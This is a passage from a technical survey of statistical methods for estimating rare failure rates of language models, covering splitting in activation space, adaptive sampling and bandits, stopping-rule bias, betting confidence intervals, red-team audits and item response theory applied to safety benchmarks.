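The last row shows the most efficient of the three activation-based versions that Liu and colleagues highlight. Another of the three did no better than direct sampling. A twofold gain is modest compared with the ideal calculation, and the standard deviation of a single run is still larger than the estimate. The averages are also too uncertain to rank the methods by accuracy. Even in the last row, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. The direct sample contained only 13 toxic stories, so its exact 95% interval is 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000.

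The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 responses each and 10,000 direct responses for comparison. For a request about illegal goods, the direct rate was 0.25% and Weighted Ensemble's average was 0.31%, while twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no failures in any run. The other two reported rates were 2.6% and 3.8%. At those rates, 1,024 direct responses would contain about 27 and 39 failures, so this test provides little evidence about rare failures.

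A more convincing advantage is that the evaluator can reuse the responses if the definition of failure changes. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the direct rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The activation-based versions of Weighted Ensemble estimated 28.5 to 29.5 from the responses already sampled. The two competing methods had been targeted at the original definition, and their estimates were about 60% too low.

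### Splitting in activation space

Small steps are awkward with prompts and responses because both are made of discrete tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by applying splitting to the model's final activations, which are continuous. They use the small transformers and random prompts from Wu and Hilton's tests, and estimate how often the model ranks one particular token highest.

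The method scores an activation by subtracting the highest score of any other token from the target token's score, so the event occurs when the result reaches zero. It first collects activations from ordinary prompts and fits a heavy-tailed distribution to them. It then raises the threshold in stages, each time discarding the activations that score below it, copying the rest, and moving the copies in small random steps. The gradient of the fitted distribution steers these steps towards activations typical of the prompts, and the method rejects any step that takes the score below the threshold.

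The result is the probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the true one. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, so more steps would not have fixed those estimates.

#### How to score the estimators

It is hard to compare estimators when the true probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Ordinary squared error almost ignores the rarest events, and a logarithmic error is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why Wu and Hilton had to adjust their estimates. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

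q^(α−2) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0. With the factor in front, a tenfold error adds about the same loss whether q is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. A second, optional factor gives the rarest events extra weight. For each event the loss is lowest when p = q, so there is no advantage in deliberately distorting an estimate.

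The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The table gives some values and leaves out ε except in the last row, where ε is a thousandth of q.

| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Ten times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| Zero | 59 | 993 |

Suppose estimator A is always ten times too high, while estimator B is exactly right for two events out of three and ten times too low for the third. At α = 1.5, B's average loss is 0.99, well below A's 2.96. At α = 2, B's loss rises to 2.23 and A's falls to 1.40, so A now has the lower loss even though its estimates are no more accurate than before.

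The same reversal happened in the real comparison, which covered 256 target tokens and eight kinds of prompt. The main competing method was Wu and Hilton's QLD, which recombines parts of observed activations and tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. At α = 1.5, splitting did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better.

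An evaluator who worries more about missing a dangerous behaviour than about raising a false alarm could therefore reasonably prefer QLD. But its tendency to overestimate is only a pattern in these tests, so a QLD estimate shouldn't be treated as an upper confidence limit. The reference probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest behaviours, because a 1-in-a-billion event would be expected only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion random prompts.

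### Rewriting whole responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a related method that replaces thresholds with a preference for high scores, which grows stronger over ten steps. Its Markov chain cuts a response at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version. Changes that raise the score are more likely to be accepted. A final calculation combines the samples from all ten strengths and removes the effect of the preference.

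*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests this on 100-token continuations of one prompt by an even smaller story model. One score was a readability formula based on the lengths of words and sentences. The chains produced about 8 million responses, using roughly as many tokens as 4.2 million direct responses. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, and their intervals in the tails were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling.

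The researchers discarded the first tenth of each chain, along with any samples that failed a standard convergence test. Even so, doubling the number of steps changed some tail estimates by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Token probabilities can make such estimates slightly more precise after sampling. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the randomness in each token choice with an average over all possible next tokens. This cut the variance of the Markov-chain estimates by a median of 12%. That reduces the standard error by only about 6%, but achieving the same reduction by sampling would have required about 900,000 more responses.

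### When the stages lead nowhere

#### A yes-or-no outcome

If the grader only labels a response as failure or not, there are no milestones. On the running grid, a sample of 1,000 random runs has a 90% chance of containing no failures. When that happens, every score is zero and the evaluator has no way to choose seeds.

In the running grid, a cell with two of the three bad ingredients fails no more often than a cell with none, so the failures themselves don't provide a graded score for reaching the rare failure in stages. Suppose another score did rise with each ingredient. About 27% of cells have at least one ingredient, 10% of those have at least two, 3.6% of those have all three, and 10% of runs in those cells fail. With 1,000 ideal samples per stage, 4,000 runs would give a relative error of about 22%, compared with about 150% for direct sampling. The estimate would leave out the ordinary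 cells, which contribute 9% of the grid's failure rate.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, instead learn a score from labelled examples. The score measures how close an input's internal representation is to those of known failures. They tested the method on handwritten digits by estimating how often small disturbances change a classifier's answer. The true rate averaged 0.40% over 100 images, and their estimate was almost exactly the same. Ordinary subset simulation with a hand-made score gave 0.96% because it counted too many near misses as failures.

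Their language-model test is weaker evidence. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and Wang and colleagues made the event rare by assuming that as few as one user in a thousand was an attacker and multiplying. They estimated the probability of landing in a region A of high scores, then converted it to the probability of a real failure T:

P(T) = P(A) × (share of A that are failures)/(share of failures that are in A).

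The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The correction also requires labelled failures from the distribution under test, which evaluators may not have when the failure is rare. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction to another style of attack, the error rose to about 42%.

#### A score that tracks something else

In the toxic-story test, the random bins were an extreme case of an uninformative score and made the method much worse than direct sampling. A score can also track what the evaluator cares about at first but become less reliable at extreme values. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, high readability scores were supposed to identify text too difficult for children. Many of the most extreme responses were gibberish, including one that repeated "ru" dozens of times, because the formula counts a long string of letters as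 a difficult word.

#### Failure regions lost early

Suppose there are two routes to failure, each responsible for half the failure rate. After the first threshold, 99.9% of samples are on route A and 0.1% are on route B, but samples on B are about a thousand times more likely to eventually fail. The evaluator keeps 100 seeds. There is a 90% chance that none of them is on route B. If none is, and small steps can't lead from A to B, the final estimate is half the true rate. If one seed is on B, that route has ten times its proper share, and the estimate is about 5.5 times too high.

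#### Samples with the same ancestors

Samples that descend from the same seed resemble each other, and a rejected step repeats the previous sample. If the 1,000 samples in each of the six stages provide only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error doubles to 46%.

Finding many failures therefore doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In the toxic-story test, the version of Weighted Ensemble that used only the toxicity score produced a sample that was 97.3% failures, but its estimates varied more from run to run than those from direct sampling. An interval that treated the failures as independent would have been far too narrow.

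### What one run can guarantee, and what repeats add

Weighted Ensemble is unbiased even with random bins, but 91% of the runs with random bins gave an estimate of zero, and the rest averaged about 20 times the direct rate. An evaluator who did only one run would almost certainly have gotten a wrong estimate, either zero or far too high.

An unbiased estimate does give a valid lower limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, an estimate that averages p and is never negative can exceed 20p at most 5% of the time, so a single run with estimate p̂ lets the evaluator say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least p̂/20. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for their method that holds at whichever stage the evaluator stops, assuming no stage overestimates its factor on average. They call it an "upper envelope", but it limits how far the estimate can exceed the true rate and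 gives no upper limit on the rate itself.

Independent repeats, each with fresh starting samples, show how much the estimates vary. For the best version of Weighted Ensemble, the 40 runs give a normal-approximation interval of about 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000. Each run counts as one observation, so correlation within a run does not invalidate the interval, but the interval does assume that 40 runs are enough to include the rare large estimates. An interval that assumes only that each estimate lies between 0 and 1 would have an upper end of at least 8.8%, thousands of times the measured rate. Drawing the same number of responses directly, 573,440, would typically produce seven failures and an exact interval of 0.5 to 2.5 per 100,000, with guaranteed coverage.

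Repeated runs can also give the same wrong answer. In the example with two routes, there is a 61% chance that five runs all miss route B and give about half the true rate. It takes about 30 runs to have a 95% chance of including route B at least once. Repeats also don't remove an error that every run shares, such as one caused by chains that are too short. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* resamples whole chains to calculate its 96% intervals, which accounts for differences between chains. But in parts of the tail, doubling the chain length moved the estimates by about half the interval's width, so longer chains would probably have helped more than additional ones.

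## What is gained by choosing runs as results arrive, and what happens to the interval?

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble moves runs towards failure while the model is still writing. In adaptive sampling, an evaluator does something similar with whole cells by looking at each result before choosing the next cell. This needs no milestones and can save many runs once some failures have appeared, but it also changes what ordinary averages and intervals mean.

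### Where the next run should go

The best choice of runs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate the grid rate precisely, the evaluator should follow Neyman allocation and improve the guesses it uses as results arrive.

Finding the worst cell is a different problem, which statisticians call best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Under a common rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), the next run always goes to the cell whose rate has the highest upper confidence limit. That limit can be high because the cell has failed often or because it has had few runs so far.

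Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, study the case where payouts are rare, as with sales from online advertisements. They start from a known lower limit on the average number of runs. Any rule that names the right arm with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true rates are, needs at least

ln(1/(2.4δ))/V*

runs on average, where V* is the evidence that the best possible allocation gains per run. To apply this to the running grid, treat each of the 1,000 combinations of language, system prompt and topic as one arm and pick the format at random. One arm fails 10% of the time and the other 999 fail once in 100,000 runs. V* is then about 0.0001, so 95% confidence takes at least 21,000 runs, slightly more than the whole budget. The best allocation gives the bad combination only about 2% of them, because the evaluator has to rule out all the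 others.

The algorithms that approach this limit recalculate the ideal allocation as they go. They also keep sampling every arm occasionally, so that a few early clean runs can't exclude one for good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a Poisson approximation, which made the computation 6 to 12 times faster but required 1% to 13% more runs.

An evaluator may instead want a list of all cells whose failure rate exceeds a threshold, such as 1 in 100. The runs should then go to the cells that are hardest to classify. Adaptive sampling saves runs by dropping a cell once its interval is entirely above or below the threshold. But by the rule of three, even a cell that never fails needs about 300 runs, so showing that the ordinary cells of the grid in the running example are below the threshold would take about 3 million.

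### A pilot that sees no failures

The simplest adaptive design has two stages. The evaluator does a pilot, estimates where failures are common, and allocates the remaining runs accordingly. On the running grid, a pilot of 2,000 random runs produces 0.22 failures on average, so the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 0.00011)^2,000 ≈ 80%.

Every estimated rate is then zero, so neither Neyman allocation nor a bandit rule has a basis for choosing one cell over another. The cross-entropy method stalls for the same reason.

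If a failure does appear, following it up takes relatively few runs. The evaluator can run the cell 50 more times to confirm that it is bad, then change one factor at a time. This gives 36 neighbouring cells, which take 1,800 runs at 50 each. The nine cells that differ only in format would usually show failures too, while the other 27 would not, so the evaluator could identify the whole bad combination.

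The table shows how much an adaptive design could reduce the variance of the grid-rate estimate if a single failure in one bad cell immediately revealed all ten, and the evaluator then used the best proposal for the remaining runs.

| Design with 20,000 runs | Variance compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| Pilot of 2,000 runs | 85% |
| Pilot of 8,000 runs | 71% |
| Updating after every run | 49% |
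| Knowing the bad cells beforehand | 11% |

A small pilot saves little because it usually finds no failures. The best two-stage design uses 40% of its budget on the pilot. Even a rule that updates after every run only reduces the variance to about half that of random sampling, because it takes 10,000 random runs on average to see the first failure in a bad cell.

### Guides that work before the first failure

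The evaluator can avoid this cold start by using information other than failure counts, such as a severity score. The pilot of 2,000 runs has an 86% chance of including at least one run from a bad cell, but only an 18% chance of including one that fails. If a grader gave suspiciously high scores to half of all responses in bad cells, including some that were not failures, the chance of a useful signal would rise to 63%.

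The evaluator can also guide the pilot with a factor already known to cause failures. Suppose they suspect one language and draw half the pilot runs from it and the other half from the whole grid. If they are right, the chance of seeing a failure in a bad cell rises from 18% to 67%. If the bad cells are in another language, the chance falls to 10%. With correct weights, the estimate stays unbiased in both cases, and a wrong guess can at most roughly double the variance.

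Results from other models can help in the same way, and this approach has been tested the most. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) assume that the evaluator has a large pool of test items but can label only some of them. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the tested model's error on each item, and the evaluator is more likely to label items with large predicted errors. The evaluator can retrain the surrogate after each label.

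In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on the hardest. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. When one network's own uncertainty guided the test, the results were worse than random sampling. On another dataset, a network was so confident in some wrong answers that its uncertainty underestimated the errors by orders of magnitude. A group of separately trained networks caught most of these mistakes. Safety tests could have the same problem, since a model may be equally confident when it gives a harmful answer.

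*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for language models. The surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and is not updated afterwards. It can be much smaller than the model under test; Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters successfully guided tests of the 70-billion version. Across four text-classification tasks, the median reduction in squared error was 32%, and random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match this.

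The method failed in one case, where the larger model guided the test of its own answers on a set of film reviews. Of the 45 items with the largest errors, 75% had wrong labels, so active testing had used its budget on mistakes in the answer key. An evaluator looking for rare failures faces the same risk, because a rule that selects apparent failures will also select grading errors.

#### Using the predictions in the estimate

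Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the surrogate twice, to choose items and to fill in the missing labels. For n items, their estimate of the average label is

(1/n) · Σ [f(X_i) + (Y_i − f(X_i)) · ξ_i/π(X_i)],

where f(X_i) is the prediction for item i, Y_i its true label, π(X_i) the probability of collecting that label, and ξ_i is 1 if the evaluator collected it and 0 otherwise. The second term corrects the prediction, and dividing by π makes up for the items that did not get a label. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Sampling should favour the items with the largest expected prediction errors.

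In a test on a survey about approval of two politicians' messages, the method needed over 85% fewer answers for one politician and over 70% fewer for the other than ordinary random sampling did to get an interval of the same width. Compared with random sampling that used the same predictions, it needed only about 25% fewer. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting people's answers rather than from choosing whom to ask.

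On the running grid, by contrast, choosing where to run could cut the variance by a factor of nine, while perfect predictions of every cell's rate would remove only the 9% of the variance that lies between cells.

Active sampling can do worse than random sampling when the predictor is poor, as happened with one trained on only ten survey answers. Retraining the predictor after every 100 new answers fixed this and saved about 30% to 35% compared with random sampling. As further protection, Zrnic and Candès mix their sampling rule with a uniform one, much like Hesterberg's defensive mixture.

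Their main intervals rely on a normal approximation, which requires that no single item contributes too much of the variance. That requirement is reasonable for a survey in which about half the people say yes, but a rare failure with a large weight violates it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) uses data to tune the sampling rule, and its guarantee also holds only for large samples.

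### Estimates that depend on when the evaluator stops

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator samples at random until the first failure, at run N, then reports 1/N. The average of this estimate over many studies is

p · ln(1/p)/(1 − p) ≈ 9.2p,

so it is about nine times too high. The median is only 44% too high, but in one study in ten the failure comes within the first 1,000 runs and the estimate is at least ten times too high.

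The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a simple correction in 1945. The evaluator continues until there are r failures, where r is at least two, and reports

(r − 1)/(N − 1).

This leaves out the last run, which is always a failure because of the stopping rule, and the result is exactly unbiased. For small rates and r above two, its relative error is about 1/√(r − 2). Stopping at ten failures gives a relative error of about 35% and takes 100,000 runs on average at this rate.

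The exact interval for one failure in N runs happens to keep its coverage when the evaluator stops at the first failure, but other stopping rules are riskier. Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and an evaluator hopes to show that it is lower. After every run, the evaluator calculates the one-sided 95% upper limit and stops if it is below 1 in 1,000. The evaluator could stop, for example, after about 3,000 runs with no failures, 4,700 with one, or 6,300 with two. Each of these results has a 5% chance on its own, but the chance of getting at least one such result within 20,000 runs is about 17%. With no limit on runs, the model would eventually pass. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that continuously checking a p-value is certain to produce a false rejection eventually.

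*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for testing software-engineering systems, uses a stopping rule of this kind and samples until a confidence interval is narrow enough. For continuous measures, it uses a t-based or bootstrap interval. If an evaluator used either interval for a yes-or-no failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the first 100 runs would contain no failures 99% of the time. The interval would then have zero width, and the study would stop.

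*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends Bayesian intervals because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping. That is correct, but these intervals, like the Beta interval, don't guarantee 95% coverage at every true rate. The paper also warns that choosing items adaptively may invalidate the stopping decision.

### Estimates that depend on which cell looks worst

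Picking the worst-looking cell causes a similar error. On the running grid with two runs per cell, the worst-looking cell will usually have one failure, an apparent rate of 50%, but its true rate is either 10% or 1 in 100,000.

More runs per cell don't remove the problem. Suppose 1,000 cells all have a failure rate of 1% and each gets 100 runs. The cell with the most failures will typically have five or six. With five, its exact 95% interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which is entirely above the true rate. In almost every such study, the interval for the cell selected this way will be too high. This is called the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses it in adaptive benchmarking.

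To keep the choice of cell from biasing the estimate, the evaluator uses the first batch only to choose a cell, then estimates that cell's failure rate from new runs alone. If 10 of 100 new runs fail, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 5.5%. This is also a valid lower limit for the worst cell in the grid, because the worst cell's rate can't be below the chosen cell's. It doesn't show that the chosen cell is the worst.

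Adaptive allocation can also make averages too low. Suppose the evaluator runs every cell of the example grid once, then does nine more runs in each cell that failed. Bad cells that pass their first run keep an estimated rate of zero, so averaging the cell rates gives about 2 failures per 100,000, when the true rate is 11. Pooling all the runs gives about 20, because most of the extra runs are in bad cells. The first runs alone would give an unbiased estimate.

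### Keeping the interval honest

To use all the runs, the evaluator has to choose cells at random with known probabilities. These probabilities can change after every result, as long as each is fixed before the run it applies to. Each failure then gets its usual importance weight, and the expected contribution of the next run is p regardless of earlier results. Setting a minimum probability for every cell limits the weights. Weighting can't correct for a rule that always picks the cell with the highest predicted rate, because every other cell then has a probability of zero.

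Kossen and colleagues need a slightly different weight because they never label the same item twice. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N items, it is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the probability with which the rule chose that item. If all remaining items were equally likely, the weight is 1. Items that the rule was unlikely to choose get larger weights. Without these weights, the estimates were clearly too high.

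Weights correct the bias at a fixed sample size, but the evaluator also needs an interval that allows for repeated checking. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas designed their betting method for this purpose. It produces a confidence sequence, which gives one interval after every run, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds.

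#### A betting interval worked through

Suppose an evaluator has seen 2 failures in 20,000 runs, each in a fresh random cell. For each candidate rate m, the imaginary bettor puts half a unit on m being too low and half on m being too high. After n runs with results x_i, each 0 or 1, the bettor has

K(m) = ½ · Π(1 + λ⁺(x_i − m)) + ½ · Π(1 − λ⁻(x_i − m)).

If m is the true rate, x_i − m averages zero, so neither bet makes money on average. As before, the 95% interval contains every m for which the bettor's money hasn't reached 20 units.

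The evaluator has to set the stakes λ⁺ and λ⁻ before seeing the result they apply to. Here λ⁻ is 0.75, so each clean run multiplies the second half by 1 + 0.75m and each failure cuts it to about a quarter of its value. For λ⁺, suppose the evaluator guessed before the study that the rate was about 10 per 100,000. The best stake under that guess is (0.0001 − m)/(m(1 − m)) for candidate rates m below the guess and zero for those above it.

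| Candidate rate per 100,000 | Money on "too low" | Money on "too high" | Total | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.9 | 0.03 | 30 | No |
| 1 | 8.3 | 0.04 | 8.3 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 13 | Yes |
| 50 | 0.5 | 57 | 57 | No |

Solving for a total of 20 gives an interval of about 0.6 to 43 per 100,000. The exact interval for a fixed sample size is 1.2 to 36, so being able to stop at any time widens the interval fairly little. A wrong guess about the rate would make the interval wider but would not reduce its coverage.

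The same method corrects the earlier test of whether a rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the bettor bets only that 1 in 1,000 is too high, with a stake of 0.75, the model passes after about 4,000 runs with no failures instead of 3,000, or about 5,800 runs with one failure instead of 4,700. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the evaluator checks.

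The bets remain fair when cells are chosen adaptively, because each weighted result still has an average of p given everything before it. The evaluator only has to divide the results by the largest possible weight, B, so that they lie between 0 and 1. This raises the upper limit after a clean study by a factor of B, as with importance sampling.

#### How much a valid adaptive interval saves

*CELEUS* (2026) combines betting intervals with a surrogate that chooses items and predicts the results of the rest. Each remaining item's chance of being chosen is at least 40% of what it would be under uniform sampling. On three classification benchmarks, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer items to reach an interval width of five percentage points than betting intervals with uniform sampling did.

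In simulated studies with a stated error rate of 5%, the interval calculated when sampling stopped missed the true value 2.1% of the time. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time. Cer-Eval uses the same results both to divide the questions into groups and to calculate the interval, but its guarantee assumes the groups were fixed beforehand.

An interval width of five percentage points is about 450 times the failure rate on the running grid, so we can infer little about rare failures from these savings. *CELEUS* also adds a margin for the difference between the pool of test items and the wider population. For its pool of 115,700 exam questions, that margin is 0.44 percentage points on either side, even if the evaluator tests every item. Reducing the margin to 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) would take a pool of about 220 million items.

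The margin is so large because it comes from Hoeffding's interval, which assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4 (*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, 2023). The variance of one random run on the running grid is about 2,300 times smaller. An evaluator who cares about rare failures can avoid this margin by drawing new prompts for every run instead of using a fixed pool.

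### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Red-teamers, people or programs that try to provoke failures, often adapt each attempt to the results so far. If 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, 4% is the success rate of that particular search. A better red-teamer might have succeeded 400 times against the same model. The probability of choosing each prompt is usually unknown, so the count can't be reweighted to estimate the grid rate.

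Zhou and colleagues ask what such a search can establish. In their audits, a failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the population and on which the model scores below a chosen threshold. They use one betting test to look for evidence that such a group exists, and another to look for evidence that the auditor's strategy won't find one. The second test can't start until the auditor has used up a budget set beforehand. Both tests remain valid however the auditor picks cases.

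The adaptive auditor trained a model to predict the scores and used an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule when no group looked bad enough. In one experiment, it audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes with accuracy between 58% and 100%, depending on the category. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a simulated test, an auditor who already knew the failure mode could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

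A passed audit is much weaker evidence. Auditors who used simple stratified sampling often missed a real failure mode and passed the model. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows the model is robust only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

The 5% minimum also hides rare problems. On the running grid, the worst group of that size includes all ten bad cells but fails only about 0.2% of the time. An audit that required 99% success in every such group would correctly find no failure mode, even though some users would see one response in ten fail.

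A search can still improve a later estimate. Once it has found the bad combination, the evaluator can do fresh random runs using the two-stratum design described earlier. This greatly improves the lower limit on the grid rate, but not the upper limit.

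## What can item response theory say about failures too rare to observe?

Item response theory (IRT) uses the results of many models on the same test to estimate, from a few responses, how a new model would perform. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it can compare people who answered different questions. Evaluators have used it to cut the cost of safety benchmarks by 80% or more. It saves runs when the aim is to rank models, but it can estimate the rate of a failure nobody has observed only by assuming the shape of the curve that relates the trait being measured to the probability of failure.

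### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The most common version for safety tests is the two-parameter logistic model. It gives the probability that model m responds safely to test item j as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a_j(θ_m − b_j))).

Here θ_m is the model's ability, its general tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, b_j, is the ability at which a model responds safely half the time. The item's discrimination, a_j, sets how sharply the probability of a safe response changes around that point. On an item with a discrimination of 1.5, a model fails 18% of the time if its ability is 1 above the difficulty, and 4.7% of the time if it is 2 above.

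The evaluator starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each item. Each entry is 1 if the response was safe and 0 if it was unsafe. Software then estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the whole table. An item that only the least safe models fail gets a low difficulty, and an item that cleanly separates safer models from less safe ones gets a high discrimination. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would fit the table equally well, so the software usually sets the average ability to about 0. It also usually sets the standard deviation of the abilities to about 1.

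Once the item parameters are known, a new model need not answer every item. The Fisher information of an item measures how much one response reveals about the model's ability:

I_j(θ) = a_j² · P(1 − P).

A test item provides the most information about a language model's ability when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 1.5 provides 0.56 units of information. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(total information), so ten such items give a standard error of about 0.42.

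An adaptive test starts by assuming the model has average ability, gives it the most informative item, updates the ability estimate and repeats. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) stop when the estimate's standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, their ability estimates from about 41 questions were close to those from all 5,600.

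Item response theory (IRT) can treat each cell of a condition grid as an item with its own difficulty and discrimination, and each run as one response. But these parameters have to be estimated from other models' responses, and running 192 models once in each of the example grid's 10,000 cells would take 1.92 million runs. With only one model, IRT adds nothing by itself. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that the IRT probability for a fixed model is then just each prompt's own success rate, written in another form.

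### What the method saves on safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 language models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and avoid common falsehoods. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, then looked for patterns in the language models' estimated abilities.

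Three factors explained 77% of the variance: refusal strictness, truthfulness and "contextual harm", which was shared by a benchmark of harmful requests and one of health questions. Models that did well on two of the harmful-request benchmarks tended to do badly on a test of needless refusals. Averaging scores from these two kinds of test partly cancels out the factor they share, which is another reason to keep harmful compliance and needless refusal separate.

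To test shorter benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly fitted the item parameters on three-quarters of the models and predicted the other models' scores on the full benchmark. They built a fixed test of 25 items for each factor and compared it with random tests of the same length. The prediction errors are on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

| Target | Error with 25 chosen items | Error with 25 random items |
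|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 |

On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items gave errors 18% to 34% lower than ten random ones, and the rankings they produced had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. But with 50 items, random selection predicted the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

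In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked how many items it takes to reproduce a full benchmark's ranking of models. They held out ten models at a time and compared the ranking from a short adaptive test with the full benchmark's, aiming for a correlation of 0.90.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random items |
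|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On the first four benchmarks, the adaptive test saved between 80% and 99.9% of the items. On HarmBench, random selection shortened the test just as well. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still below 0.90 after 3,000.

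Most of the 99.9% reduction in items comes from redundancy in the benchmark. A random sample of 38 AIR-Bench items, a 99.3% reduction, already gave a correlation of 0.93 without any model of the items. Adaptive choice is still worthwhile if each response is expensive and the evaluator will test many models, but the fair comparison is with a small random sample.

The item parameters may also carry over poorly to new models. Both safety studies split their models at random, so the held-out models resembled the others and the results give little evidence about a developer's strongest model yet. Li, Tang and colleagues report that their parameters carried over reasonably well to newer models and unfamiliar model families, but they had over 3,000 models to learn from. With few models, simpler methods may do better. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*,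 Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used results from 30 models to choose informative, non-redundant questions, then predicted the full score by regression. This gave smaller errors and better rankings than the IRT methods they tested.

### Why a good ranking does not give a rare rate

An error of 0.04 is 400 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. This error is an average over models with very different scores, so the error for a nearly perfect model may be smaller. But even the full set of benchmarks could not measure a rate that low. If a model passed all 5,067 items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept, and the items were a random sample of requests, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be about 6 in 10,000 by the rule of three.

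Their data also contain only one response per item, collected at temperature zero, which removes nearly all randomness. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 runs at an ordinary temperature, the table will almost always record a pass. Angell and colleagues found many such failures when they sampled each request 10,000 times.

Researchers then remove the items that nobody fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all models agreed. Spagliardi and colleagues did the same when choosing their fixed subsets, by dropping items with a variance of 0.01 or less (one dissenting model out of 82 gives a variance of 0.012). Li, Tang and colleagues discarded any question that more than 95% of models answered correctly. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) removed 1,685 items, 8% of their total, because every generative model gave the same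 answer. Safety questions made up a large share of the removed items.

Dropping items that every model passes is sensible for ranking, because those items can't separate the models. For rare failures, it removes the conditions where the evaluator needs to know whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Keeping the items would not help much. Without a prior, the fitted difficulty of an item that no model fails goes to minus infinity, which implies a failure rate of exactly zero. The normal approximation has the same problem, because its confidence interval has zero width when no failures are observed.

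Adaptive testing makes the problem worse because it selects items by their Fisher information, which shrinks as failures become rarer. An item that the model fails once in 10,000 runs provides about 2,500 times less information than an equally discriminating item that it fails half the time, so most runs go to items with common failures. Similarly, *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the information in the data for logistic models in general grows with the number of events rather than the number of observations.

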